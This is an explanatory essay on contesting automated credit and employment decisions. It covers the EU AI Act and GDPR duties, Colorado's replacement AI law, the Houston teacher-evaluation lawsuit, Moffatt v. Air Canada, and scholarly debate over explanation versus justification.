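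Sampling gives an applicant little assurance about a single refusal. In Lim and Yong's test, a sample had five parts: the first, the last and three chosen at random from the other 161. If exactly one of those 161 was false, the sample had a 3 in 161 chance of including it, or about 1.9%. A provider that cheated this way every time would have a 95% chance of being caught over 160 independent audits, but the applicant has only one refusal to check. The auditor must also choose the sample after the provider has committed. If the provider instead derives the sample from its own commitment, it can keep trying new commitments until the sample misses the false part. On a small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

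*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also checks samples, but it takes them from the provider's normal system without slowing it down. It is meant to catch providers that quietly substitute a cheaper model, and it may do that well. But under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass, so the check could miss a changed loan recommendation, which takes only one token.

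FlashProve and Sable avoid the rounding problem by converting the model to whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order. The converted model differs slightly from the original. Sable's version of one model had the same most probable next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. The lender therefore has to make its decisions with the converted model from the start. If it used the original and proved the result with the converted one, the proof would only show what a similar model would have produced.

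A proof can also connect a decision to an audit. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that an auditor could confirm that the running model is the one outsiders evaluated. Somebody still has to match the running model to the evaluated one because, as Lim and Yong put it, a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name".

### A valid proof of a wrong refusal

The lender could produce a valid proof for the refused applicant, because the committed formula does give a score below 500 for an income of 2,400 euros and two missed payments. If the credit bureau signed its data, the proof could even show that the lender had used them unaltered. But the data would still be wrong, because the bureau itself mixed up the two customers. Song explicitly states that a proof does not cover whether information from outside tools is true.

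If the proof stated the inputs, she would at least see the two missed payments. If the lender also kept the inputs secret to protect its data sources, she would be mathematically certain that it had followed its rule but would have no way to find the mistake.

A formula that deducted points from women would pass just as easily, and she couldn't object to it because it would be secret. The lender could prove more about the formula, for instance by opening the commitment for sex to show that it contains zero. But someone has to think to ask for this, and the formula might use another input, such as years out of work, that has much the same effect.

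*Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) distinguishes whether a system follows its rules from whether those rules are the right ones. Fixing a rule in advance works well for a bridge that must carry a certain weight. Kroll considers it insufficient where rules are complex, disputed or need interpretation, which is often where people most want to use AI. In such cases, an oversight body has to examine what happened and decide afterwards which decisions were acceptable. The lender's procedure includes a step like this, in which a loan officer reviews every score from 450 to 499. A proof can establish that the applicant's score was in that range, but only the officer can answer for not making an exception.

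## What the law requires to be explained, kept and reviewed

Where no law requires it to keep records, a lender can choose to preserve thorough records and old versions of its software, or to delete everything a week after refusing an applicant. The applicant can insist only on what the law requires, and laws differ in whether they regulate the AI system or the decision about her.

### The AI Act's duties

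Most of the duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act concern high-risk AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and sells or uses it under its own name, while a deployer uses the system in its work. A lender that buys scoring software is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both.

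The lender's simple formula might fall outside the Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Employees wrote the formula by hand, so it arguably doesn't infer anything. The Act would clearly apply if the lender had trained a scoring model on past loans or used a language model.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text. Six provisions could bear on the refused loan:

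| Article | What it requires | Who owes it | Applies to credit scoring from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Technical documentation of the system | Provider, to authorities | 2 December 2027 |
| 12 | A system that can log events automatically | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | Instructions for use | Provider, to the deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| 43 | An assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements | Provider | 2 August 2026, but with little to assess until 2 December 2027 |
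| 73(6) | An investigation after a serious incident | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | An explanation of a decision | Deployer, to the affected person | 2 August 2026 |

The technical documentation describes the system in general. Mahale singles out the requirement to explain how software components "build on or feed into each other". Meeting it would produce a diagram of the lender's process. A reviewer could learn from the diagram that payment histories come from a credit bureau, but not which payment records arrived for this applicant.

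Article 13 requires transparency towards the deployer, here the lender. The provider must tell the lender how accurate the system is, when it might fail and how to collect and interpret its logs. This could make the lender's staff more careful with a score of 470. Article 13 doesn't give the applicant a right to see any of this information.

Providers of credit-scoring systems carry out the Article 43 conformity assessment themselves, although it resembles an audit. The July amendment lists the kinds of systems that outside assessors can qualify to assess, and biometric uses are the only ones it includes from Annex III. The provider's assessment also takes place before the system has refused anyone credit.

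Article 73(6) comes closer to requiring a review of a past event. After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Act limits serious incidents to those incidents or malfunctions that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. One wrong refusal probably doesn't qualify. A model that deducted points from women might, as a breach of fundamental rights obligations. The stray payment is harder to fit into any category, since the software did what its designers intended with the data it received.

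### The right to an explanation

Only Article 86 gives the applicant herself a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. A person whom such a decision significantly affects can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. She only has to consider that effect adverse to her health, safety or fundamental rights, a condition that Mahale calls "unusually claimant-friendly". But she has to ask for the explanation, whereas the Digital Services Act requires platforms to send users a statement of reasons unprompted.

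The lender might answer: "Our software gave you 470 points. We require 500, and a loan officer saw no reason for an exception." That describes the software's role and arguably the main elements of the decision. Whether the lender must also mention the two missed payments depends on how much detail the main elements must be described in. In Mahale's reading, neither part of the duty covers how the software produced its output, and a search for the cause would have to start there. The duty falls on the deployer, so the software company owes the applicant no explanation under this article, even if it knows the model far better than the lender does.

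Article 86 covers a gap in the GDPR. The GDPR's right to an explanation, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in the Dun & Bradstreet case, concerns automated decisions. If a loan officer weighed the score and then refused the applicant, the applicant may have no such right under the GDPR, but she could still use Article 86 because the officer acted on the basis of the software's output. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her the same right.

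### Sixteen months without a logging duty

The duty to explain starts before the duties to keep the records that could support the explanation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, including the duties to document, log and give instructions, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendment left the starting date for Chapter IX, which contains Articles 73 and 86, at 2 August 2026.

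So for sixteen months, as Mahale points out, people can demand explanations and providers must investigate serious incidents, but the Act doesn't yet require anyone to keep the logs needed for either. A lender explaining the refusal in December 2026 could rely on whatever records it happened to have. Other laws, including the GDPR, may still require records.

Mahale treats the right to an explanation as available now, and the dates in the amended text support this, but Article 111(2) makes it less certain. Under that provision, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before "the date of application of Chapter III" only if the design of those systems changes significantly from that date on. If that date is 2 December 2027, every credit-scoring system now in use predates it. On a literal reading, the lender could then refuse to explain anything, and Article 86 would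 not yet have helped anyone despite being in force since August.

A court might well reject this. The phrase is ambiguous because Chapter III now has several dates of application, and it would be odd to leave a right in force while exempting every system it could apply to. The exemption is clearer for logging. A lender that started using its model in November 2027 and never significantly changed the design wouldn't have to add logs under Article 12. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

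### What the logs must contain

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may become a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release;
- helping deployers monitor how it operates.

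These purposes concern the system's behaviour over time. A provider might meet them by logging daily approval rates, average scores and software faults, so that the applicant would appear only as part of an average. A more conscientious provider could log every input to every score. Under Article 12, the provider can choose any level of detail that suits the system's intended purpose.

The Act prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces from a camera with a database. Those logs must show

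- when each use began and ended;
- which reference database the system checked;
- which input data led to a match;
- who verified the result.

This list would suit the refused applicant's case well, because she was also misidentified. A log with the same four items would show when the lender looked her up, that it used the bureau's database and which details produced the match. The last entry would be blank because no employee checked the match. Legislators presumably required these entries for biometric identification because a false match can lead to an arrest. The Act doesn't require any of them for credit scoring, where the same kind of mistake can lead to a refused loan.

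Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, while providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Mahale notes that the description of the system therefore outlasts the record of what it did by a factor of twenty. An applicant refused on 14 October who complained the following May could find the logs gone, although a diagram of the lender's process would be kept for years. If the lender rents a language model and buys data from a bureau, three companies may each hold part of the log. Banks and other financial institutions can keep their logs under existing financial record-keeping rules, which may require them to be kept longer but were not designed for tracing an output to its cause.

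The GDPR restricts how long companies can store personal data, which is an argument for the short period. But six months is a minimum, so a lender could keep the record of a refusal longer in case of a complaint and delete its other records.

From December 2027, a competent authority will be able to demand a provider's logs if it gives reasons. The AI Act gives the applicant no equivalent right. The European Commission's AI Office can also order operators under its supervision to retain data and documents, which would stop a company from deleting evidence during an investigation. Neither power would produce a record of an individual decision if the provider chose to log only averages.

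### The European logging standard

It may be too early to criticise the logging rules for being thin, because EU product laws often state a goal and leave the technical details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. A draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, was in public enquiry until 20 August 2026 and could specify exactly what a credit-scoring log should contain.

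Mahale takes this objection seriously and looked up what the Commission asked for. The request, from June 2025, contains 32 words on record-keeping. They require specifications that cover all the elements of Article 12 but name no item that a log should contain. The Act thus relies on the standard for details, and the request for the standard refers back to the Act.

The standard's drafters could still go further than the request, and requiring a record of each decision's inputs would close much of the gap. Mahale, writing in September, hadn't seen the draft and so leaves open whether it does this. Even if it does, providers could choose not to follow the standard, since they can show compliance in other ways. Mahale also found no harmonised standard for the AI Act in the EU's Official Journal, where a reference must appear before providers can rely on the presumption of conformity.

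Mahale proposes a specification with three levels that go beyond what the Act requires. At the first, a reviewer can reconstruct, in order, the steps that led to a decision. At the second, the reviewer can change one step and rerun the rest with the original random numbers. At the third, the conclusion about the cause should include a statement of its uncertainty and hold up against a critic trying to refute it. The first level would be enough to find the stray payment if the log included the details of each account. No provider has yet tried to meet the specification, and its cost estimates are based on reasoning rather than measurement.

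### Human intervention under the GDPR

The GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make them if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented or if a law authorises them. In the first two cases, Article 22(3) requires the company to at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

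This has applied since 2018. Unlike any of the AI Act's six provisions, it would let the applicant, if software alone had refused her, make the lender assign a person to her case, tell that person that she had never been a customer of the phone company, and ask for a different result. A separate article lets her have inaccurate personal data corrected, which would remove the stray payment.

Article 22(3) doesn't specify what the reviewer must examine, though, so an employee could open her file, see two missed payments, calculate 470 again and confirm the refusal. The article also doesn't require a record of the original decision, or specify which threshold applies if the lender has since changed it.

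The word "solely" is harder to apply, because the lender's procedure sends scores like hers to a loan officer, so a person may already have taken part in refusing her. If the officer really considered her case, the decision wasn't solely automated, and Article 22(3) doesn't entitle her to another review, even though she had no chance to speak. If the officer approved whatever the software recommended, she can argue that the decision was automated in substance. Her argument is supported by a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where a lender draws strongly on it. To make that argument, she would need to know what the officer did, and the lender may have no record of it.

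### Colorado's law

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have given people in her position unusually broad rights. If AI was a substantial factor in an unfavourable decision, the company would have had to give its reasons, say how much AI had contributed, and disclose the type and source of the data. The person could then have corrected wrong data and appealed.

That law never took effect. The state postponed it to 30 June 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that on 27 April a federal court temporarily barred its enforcement. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes as a lighter-touch regime.

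The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. So in early December 2026, Colorado has no AI law in force that would help a refused applicant. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit might delay the new law too, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the starting date.

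| | 2024 law | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duties about the system | Risk management, impact assessments, steps against discrimination | Documentation from the developer to the deployer |
| Explanation after a refusal | Reasons, AI's contribution, type and source of data | The decision and AI's role, within 30 days; types and sources of data on request |
| Wrong data | Correction | Correction, except of opinions, predictions and scores |
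| Another look | Appeal | Human review and reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

Colorado mostly removed requirements about the system as a whole. It kept weaker versions of the rights concerning individual decisions, so the replacement is still closer to what the applicant needs than most of the AI Act or New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly audits. The main loss is the duty to give reasons. US federal law already requires lenders to give them for loan decisions, and a Colorado lender can send a single notice if it meets both federal and state requirements.

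The law also applies when a person makes the final decision, provided the software's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. A loan officer's involvement therefore doesn't remove the applicant's rights, although it can under the GDPR. California's rules, which start on the same day, are closer to the GDPR. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they cover only decisions made without human involvement, and that such involvement requires a reviewer who can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

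Suppose a lender in Denver refused the applicant on 14 January 2027. The law would cover the lender's simple formula because it applies to technology that computes scores from personal data to help make decisions, whether or not that technology uses machine learning. By 13 February, the lender would have to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language and tell her about her rights. She could ask for the software's version number and the sources of her data. The lender might satisfy that request by answering "payment history, from a credit bureau", so she would also have to ask for the data themselves to see the phone account.

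She could demand a correction of the stray payment, but not of the 470, which is a score, or of an employee's note calling her a poor risk, which is an opinion. She could also ask for a human review, which the law defines much more precisely than the GDPR does. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available and "not default to the system output". A reviewer who only recalculated the 470 from the lender's file would not meet these requirements if the phone company's records were available.

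Companies must keep the records reasonably necessary to show that they complied for at least three years after the decision, compared with the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. The law gives version identifiers and lists of changes as examples, which a reviewer could use to identify the formula the lender used. It doesn't explicitly require the lender to keep a record of the two payments it counted. Without some record of the primary evidence, a lender would find it difficult to prove that its reviewer had considered it. However, that record would document the review and not necessarily the refusal.

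The phrase "commercially reasonable", which the statute doesn't define, could also deprive her of the review. A lender might argue that paying a trained employee to reconsider a small loan costs more than the loan would earn. The attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed a first draft on 11 August and took comments until 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of companies' obligations.

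If the lender ignored her request, she couldn't sue under this law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. If the lender could still fix the violation, the attorney general must usually notify it and allow 60 days before going to court. Crenshaw quotes the department as planning to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", and one ignored request probably wouldn't qualify. For the fiscal year in which the law takes effect, the legislature gave the department $46,190 to implement it, assuming the work would take 0.4 of an additional full-time employee.

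## Who reviews the decision, and what they need to know

Colorado's law would entitle the refused applicant to a human review, but the lender would supply the reviewer. Whether a review helps her depends on who conducts it, which standard they apply and whether they can change the result.

Her possible forums have different weaknesses. The lender's complaints office could approve the loan, but its employees work for the lender. A regulator might be able to fine the lender but not grant a loan. A court is independent and its orders are binding, but as Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) note in *Conceptualising Contestability*, cost, time and ignorance of their legal rights can stop people from going to court. Internal appeals can be difficult too. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision to moderate their content. Many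 had trouble, for example because the platform gave no instructions or never replied.

The reviewer also needs a standard to judge the decision against, which an explanation doesn't provide. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Contestable Black Boxes* that explanations describe how an algorithm reached a decision, while someone who contests the decision wants to know whether it followed the rules. Their example is Lufthansa, whose automated pricing raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. Lufthansa at first told Germany's competition authority that the algorithm had acted autonomously. The authority replied that this made no difference. It cleared the airline because the cheaper seats had sold out before the more expensive ones went on sale, and prices in each category were comparable to those of previous years. Both facts were about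 sales and prices, so the authority could check them without studying the algorithm.

Aler Tubella and colleagues propose that organisations write such rules down in advance, precisely enough for software to check a contested decision against them. The lender's rule might be to count a missed payment only if the name, date of birth and address on the account all match the applicant's. The phone account has a different address, so the refusal would fail the check, exposing the error. But if the rule required only the name and date of birth to match, the refusal would pass. They expect the method to work best where the rules are clear and depend little on facts about the outside world, such as whether a missed payment is really the applicant's.

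### The Houston teachers' case

Teachers in Houston, Texas, had a forum with proper hearings but couldn't check the main evidence against them. From 2011 the city's school district appraised them partly with software called EVAAS, from the company SAS. It compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The teacher's rating depended on an index:

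index = score / standard error

The index is a teacher's score divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the score is. An index of 2 or more earned the best of five ratings, and one below −2 earned the worst. A teacher with a score of −3 and a standard error of 1.50 has an index of −2.00 and gets the second-worst rating, but if the standard error were 1.49, her index would be −2.01 and she would get the worst. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between an index of −1.99 and one of −2.01.

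For two years, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing contracts. It aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, but it removed only 20% to 25% of them in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014. The teachers' union identified 12 members whose contracts the district had terminated over low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to other posts without going through termination proceedings.

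The union and nine teachers sued. In May 2017, in *Houston Federation of Teachers vs. Houston Independent School District*, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered whether the case could go to trial. Texas law already let a teacher facing dismissal bring a representative, cross-examine witnesses, present evidence to a hearing examiner and address the school board. But SAS kept its equations and code secret, even from the district. The district didn't verify the scores or hire anyone else to do so, and it conceded that teachers who tried to reproduce their own scores would fail. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher but still couldn't reproduce the scores.

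The district admitted that a score could be wrong, and that it would not promptly correct one even after someone found a mistake. Changing one teacher's data meant paying SAS to repeat the analysis for the whole district, which could alter every other teacher's results. The court called this "house-of-cards fragility". Because the scores depended on each other, a teacher needed the data behind everyone's scores to verify her own. The loan applicant's score is easier to verify because it depends only on her own income and missed payments.

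The US Constitution forbids a state to take someone's property without due process, and courts treat a teacher's contract as property. Before dismissing her, the district must at least tell her why in enough detail for her to show any error. The court followed a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. An appeals court overturned the dismissals because the samples no longer existed and the controllers couldn't have them retested, even though they had received a description of the laboratory's methods and could question its director. Houston's teachers likewise had general information about EVAAS but couldn't test the result.

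The district objected that due process didn't entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. The court agreed, but said the district couldn't use those secrets to justify violating its employees' rights. If the algorithm had to stay secret, the proper remedy was to overturn the policy of basing such decisions on it.

The district had asked the Texas court to reject all the claims without a trial, and the court refused only for the due process claim, which could still go to trial. It rejected the claim that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching, because governments may use "blunt tools" and one of the teachers' experts had conceded that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The teachers could therefore dispute whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly, but not whether the district should judge them by such scores.

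The district settled in October 2017, before the case went to trial (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). It agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" scores to dismiss teachers. It had ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The teachers had sued to end the practice and hadn't asked for damages, and the court never decided whether any particular score was wrong.

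An explanation such as "your students' reading scores grew more slowly than average" wouldn't have resolved the court's objection, because a teacher couldn't have used it to check the calculation. The court also defined an accurate score as one calculated from the right data. By that standard, the loan applicant would need to see both the formula and which payments the lender had counted. But she couldn't rely on the ruling, because constitutional due process binds public bodies and her lender is a private company.

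### Reasons given at the time

US courts also judge a federal agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave when it acted, a rule that comes from the Supreme Court's 1943 decision in SEC v. Chenery. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during the company's reorganisation, relying on earlier court decisions about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those decisions didn't support the Commission, and it refused to uphold the order on grounds the Commission hadn't used. The Commission then reached the same result by relying on its own experience and the statute it enforced, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

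In Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California (2020), the Supreme Court applied the rule even though the late reasons came from the head of the agency. In 2017 the department's acting secretary, Elaine Duke, ended DACA, a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the US as children. Duke relied on the attorney general's view that the programme was unlawful. After a lower court found this explanation inadequate, the next secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, defended Duke's decision in a new memo that gave additional reasons.

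The Supreme Court refused to consider the new reasons because Nielsen had chosen to defend the old decision instead of making a new one. Duke's own reasons weren't enough because she hadn't considered whether to keep the protection from deportation while ending benefits such as work permits, or how much people had come to rely on the programme.

Chief Justice John Roberts's two main arguments for the rule were that people can respond properly to an agency's reasons only if the agency states them when it acts, and that an agency may offer a new reason during a lawsuit only because it is convenient. Justice Brett Kavanaugh disagreed about Nielsen's memo. He thought the rule should stop lawyers from inventing reasons in court, but shouldn't stop the responsible official from explaining the decision more fully.

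The Chenery rule doesn't bind the private lender, but it would be useful in a review. Suppose the loan officer recorded "two missed payments" as the reason for refusing. A reviewer then finds that one of those payments belongs to someone else, and the lender replies that it would have refused the applicant anyway because she had recently changed jobs. Under the Chenery rule, the reviewer would set the refusal aside. The lender could reconsider the application and refuse it because of her job, but it would have to give that reason openly, and she could answer that her new job is permanent.

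Running the original version of the formula after a complaint wouldn't break such a rule, because it recovers the reason the lender acted on and doesn't add a new one, but asking a language model for a convincing defence of the refusal would break it.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A forum can sometimes hold an organisation to account without knowing how its software works. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt looked for flights on Air Canada's website. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) recounts that the site's chatbot suggested Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively, and that employees later said the airline didn't allow this. The chatbot's answer included a link to a page that contradicted it, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*.

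The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, Canada, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, as Thompson (2024) explains in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare.

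The tribunal rejected all of the airline's defences. The airline suggested in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website. Customers didn't have to check one part of the website against another, according to Business Law Today. The tribunal also dismissed the airline's argument based on its contract terms because the airline didn't provide a copy of them, according to Foster & Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*.

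The tribunal needed to know what the chatbot had told Moffatt, who had kept a screenshot. It compared that statement with the airline's actual policy and the two fares. It didn't need to know why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The case is strong evidence against the view that accountability always requires an explanation of the system, though it was one small claim with an obvious error.

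A negligence claim still depends on how careful the airline was. Strict liability removes that question too, because a party must pay for certain kinds of harm however careful it was. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software, though a claimant must still show that the product was defective. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help someone who was refused a loan.

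A stricter law could make lenders compensate everyone they wrongly refuse. Lenders then couldn't escape liability by blaming the credit bureau, the software company or the employee who skipped the check. But the applicant would have to know that the refusal was wrong. Moffatt learned of the error from the airline's employees, whereas the lender doesn't have to tell the applicant about the phone company. Compensation also wouldn't correct her file, so the next lender to use the same bureau might refuse her for the same reason.

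The lender's incentive to fix the cause depends on how many people claim. Suppose 3% of its 5,000 refusals a year involve someone else's missed payment, and each of these 150 people could claim 500 euros. If they all did, the lender would owe 75,000 euros a year. Checking the payments in every file might cost 4 euros per refusal, or 20,000 euros a year, so the lender would save money by checking. If only one in ten discovered the mistake and claimed, the lender would owe 7,500 euros, and it would be cheaper to let the mistakes continue than to check the files.

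### Does the reviewer need an explanation or a justification?

The computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer also distinguish explanations from justifications. If the two serve different purposes, as they argue, a forum that judges decisions might need only the justification.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that what matters to people subject to automated decisions is a right to a justification, not an explanation. They imagine John, who donates blood to find out whether he has an infectious disease because that is easier than going to his doctor. His wish to be tested explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without endangering anyone who received his blood. They compare automated decisions with those of a trial judge. An appeals court asks whether the judge's stated reasons are sound, and doesn't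 try to find out what really moved the judge.

Suppose a reviewer asks the lender to justify its refusal. The lender answers that people who score below 500 often fail to repay, and that two missed payments are a fair reason for caution. These are good reasons, and a reviewer who considered only their quality would uphold the refusal, even though it rests on a factual mistake about the applicant. Babic and colleagues note that appeals courts usually accept the facts as the trial court found them, so a reviewer who worked the same way could miss the mistake.

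A more demanding kind of justification would expose the error. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that contestability depends less on transparency than on justifiability, which they define as an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct. To show that this refusal was correct, the lender would have to show that both missed payments were the applicant's, and it couldn't. A faithful explanation of the refusal wouldn't require that evidence.

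Babic and colleagues also accept justifications written after the decision, because a reason can be good no matter when someone thinks of it. Although this seems to conflict with the Chenery rule, the two can apply to different questions. The applicant's recent change of job may be relevant to whether she should get a loan now, even if nobody considered it in October. But a reason that nobody had in October can't help show that the lender treated her properly then.

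Ignoring the real reason for a decision is risky where discrimination is possible. Suppose a lender deducts 100 points from women's scores, and refuses a woman whose income was too low anyway. It can justify the refusal by her income and never mention the deduction. Babic and colleagues allow that evidence of a bribe would matter in reviewing a judge's decision, and secretly deducting points from women seems a similar exception. But a reviewer can't know that the exception applies without some evidence of what produced the decision.

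*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of an algorithm that correctly labels someone a dangerous criminal, but does so because of the person's race. Race would be an unacceptable consideration even though the label was justified. A reviewer therefore needs to know which considerations contributed to the decision, but not the technical details of how the software processed them.

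Robbins argues that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, whoever or whatever makes it. A move in a board game needs no explanation, but a loan refusal does, so he concludes that opaque machine learning shouldn't be used for loan decisions. He adds that explainable machine learning would be redundant here, because people who can judge its explanations must already know which considerations are acceptable, and could write those into ordinary software. Babic and colleagues reply that people may agree on the considerations without knowing how much weight each deserves. For example, a law school might decide to consider only grades and test scores, and use machine learning to find the best way to combine them.

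The lender's formula already meets Robbins's demand, because employees wrote it by hand and it considers only income and missed payments. It still produced a wrong refusal. Robbins would direct the explanation mainly at the person using the software, because an applicant couldn't judge whether, say, her ratio of debt to income justified a refusal. That is reasonable for ratios. But the loan officer doesn't know whether the applicant ever had an account with the phone company, and she does. (Robbins accepts that people may also need explanations to contest incorrect decisions.)

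An applicant might accept every fact in her file but object to the reasoning. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that there is no good alternative to an explanation in such cases, because nobody can rebut an argument without knowing what it was. Henin and Le Métayer have proposed a procedure in which people suggest a different dividing line between approval and refusal, and the system has to justify its own. This would work with the lender's formula, because the applicant could propose that a single missed payment shouldn't count, and the lender could check whether past customers with one missed payment had repaid their loans. Buijsman objects that nobody is sure where an opaque system's existing line is, so it is hard to say what the alternative would change.

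The information the applicant needs therefore depends on her complaint. If the data are wrong, she needs the data and their source. If she objects to the reasoning, she needs an explanation of it, and the lender needs to justify it. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) similarly hold in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale as well as about the system. Moffatt needed neither kind of transparency, because the airline's own policy showed that the chatbot was wrong.

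### When an explanation shifts the blame

Explanations might also make it harder to hold the right party to account. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) builds on earlier studies in which people blamed algorithms for harm, sometimes about as much as they blamed humans. People tend to blame those who seem to act for reasons. If a system's decisions come with reasons, people may therefore blame the system more and the company that built it less.

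The people subject to the decision may also be blamed for it. A counterfactual explanation tells them what they could have changed, which suggests that they were in control. If the lender tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment, this implies that she should have paid her bills on time, even though she had no control over the other customer's payment and the lender could have checked whose it was. Lima and colleagues add that a company could exploit this by choosing explanations that draw attention to the applicant's conduct or the software's role.

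The staff who use a system might also be blamed for its developers' mistakes, because they are closest to the harmful decision. Lima and colleagues say less about this and leave it for future research. A loan officer who signed the refusal would be easy to blame, even if the credit bureau had caused the error and a manager had cut the time for checks.

The argument is plausible, but Lima and colleagues did not run an experiment to test whether explanations have these effects. Air Canada tried to shift responsibility onto its chatbot without explaining how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal wasn't persuaded. The content of an explanation probably also matters. An applicant who is told "you missed two payments" may blame herself. If the lender instead says "we counted a payment to this phone company and did not check that it was yours", she can see what the lender failed to do.

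Lima and colleagues consider explanations necessary for using such systems responsibly. But they recommend models that people can understand directly over explanations added afterwards, and they also recommend laws that settle in advance what developers, users and others must answer for. If the law already made the lender responsible for confirming whose payments it counted, an explanation that emphasised the applicant's payment history wouldn't change who had to answer for the mistake.

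### Reviewers who can't disagree with the system

A reviewer can have a good explanation and a clear standard and still approve whatever the software recommends. The Houston district argued that a teacher's score was only one factor, which a hearing officer might or might not consider. The Texas court thought it "beggars belief" that an officer would or could freely disregard the score that the district itself used to identify ineffective teachers. The teachers also alleged that supervisors had to match their ratings of classroom teaching to the scores. The district denied this, and the evidence conflicted. If the allegation was true, the classroom ratings looked like independent human judgement but partly repeated the software's scores.

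Buijsman describes several studies that show how hard it is to use a system's advice well. In one, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Those without help were right 55.5% of the time, while those advised by a system that was 86% accurate were right 53.9% of the time, because they usually kept their first answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse and spent less time on the task than those with a 75% accurate one. Loan officers might therefore become less careful if their lender improved its software.

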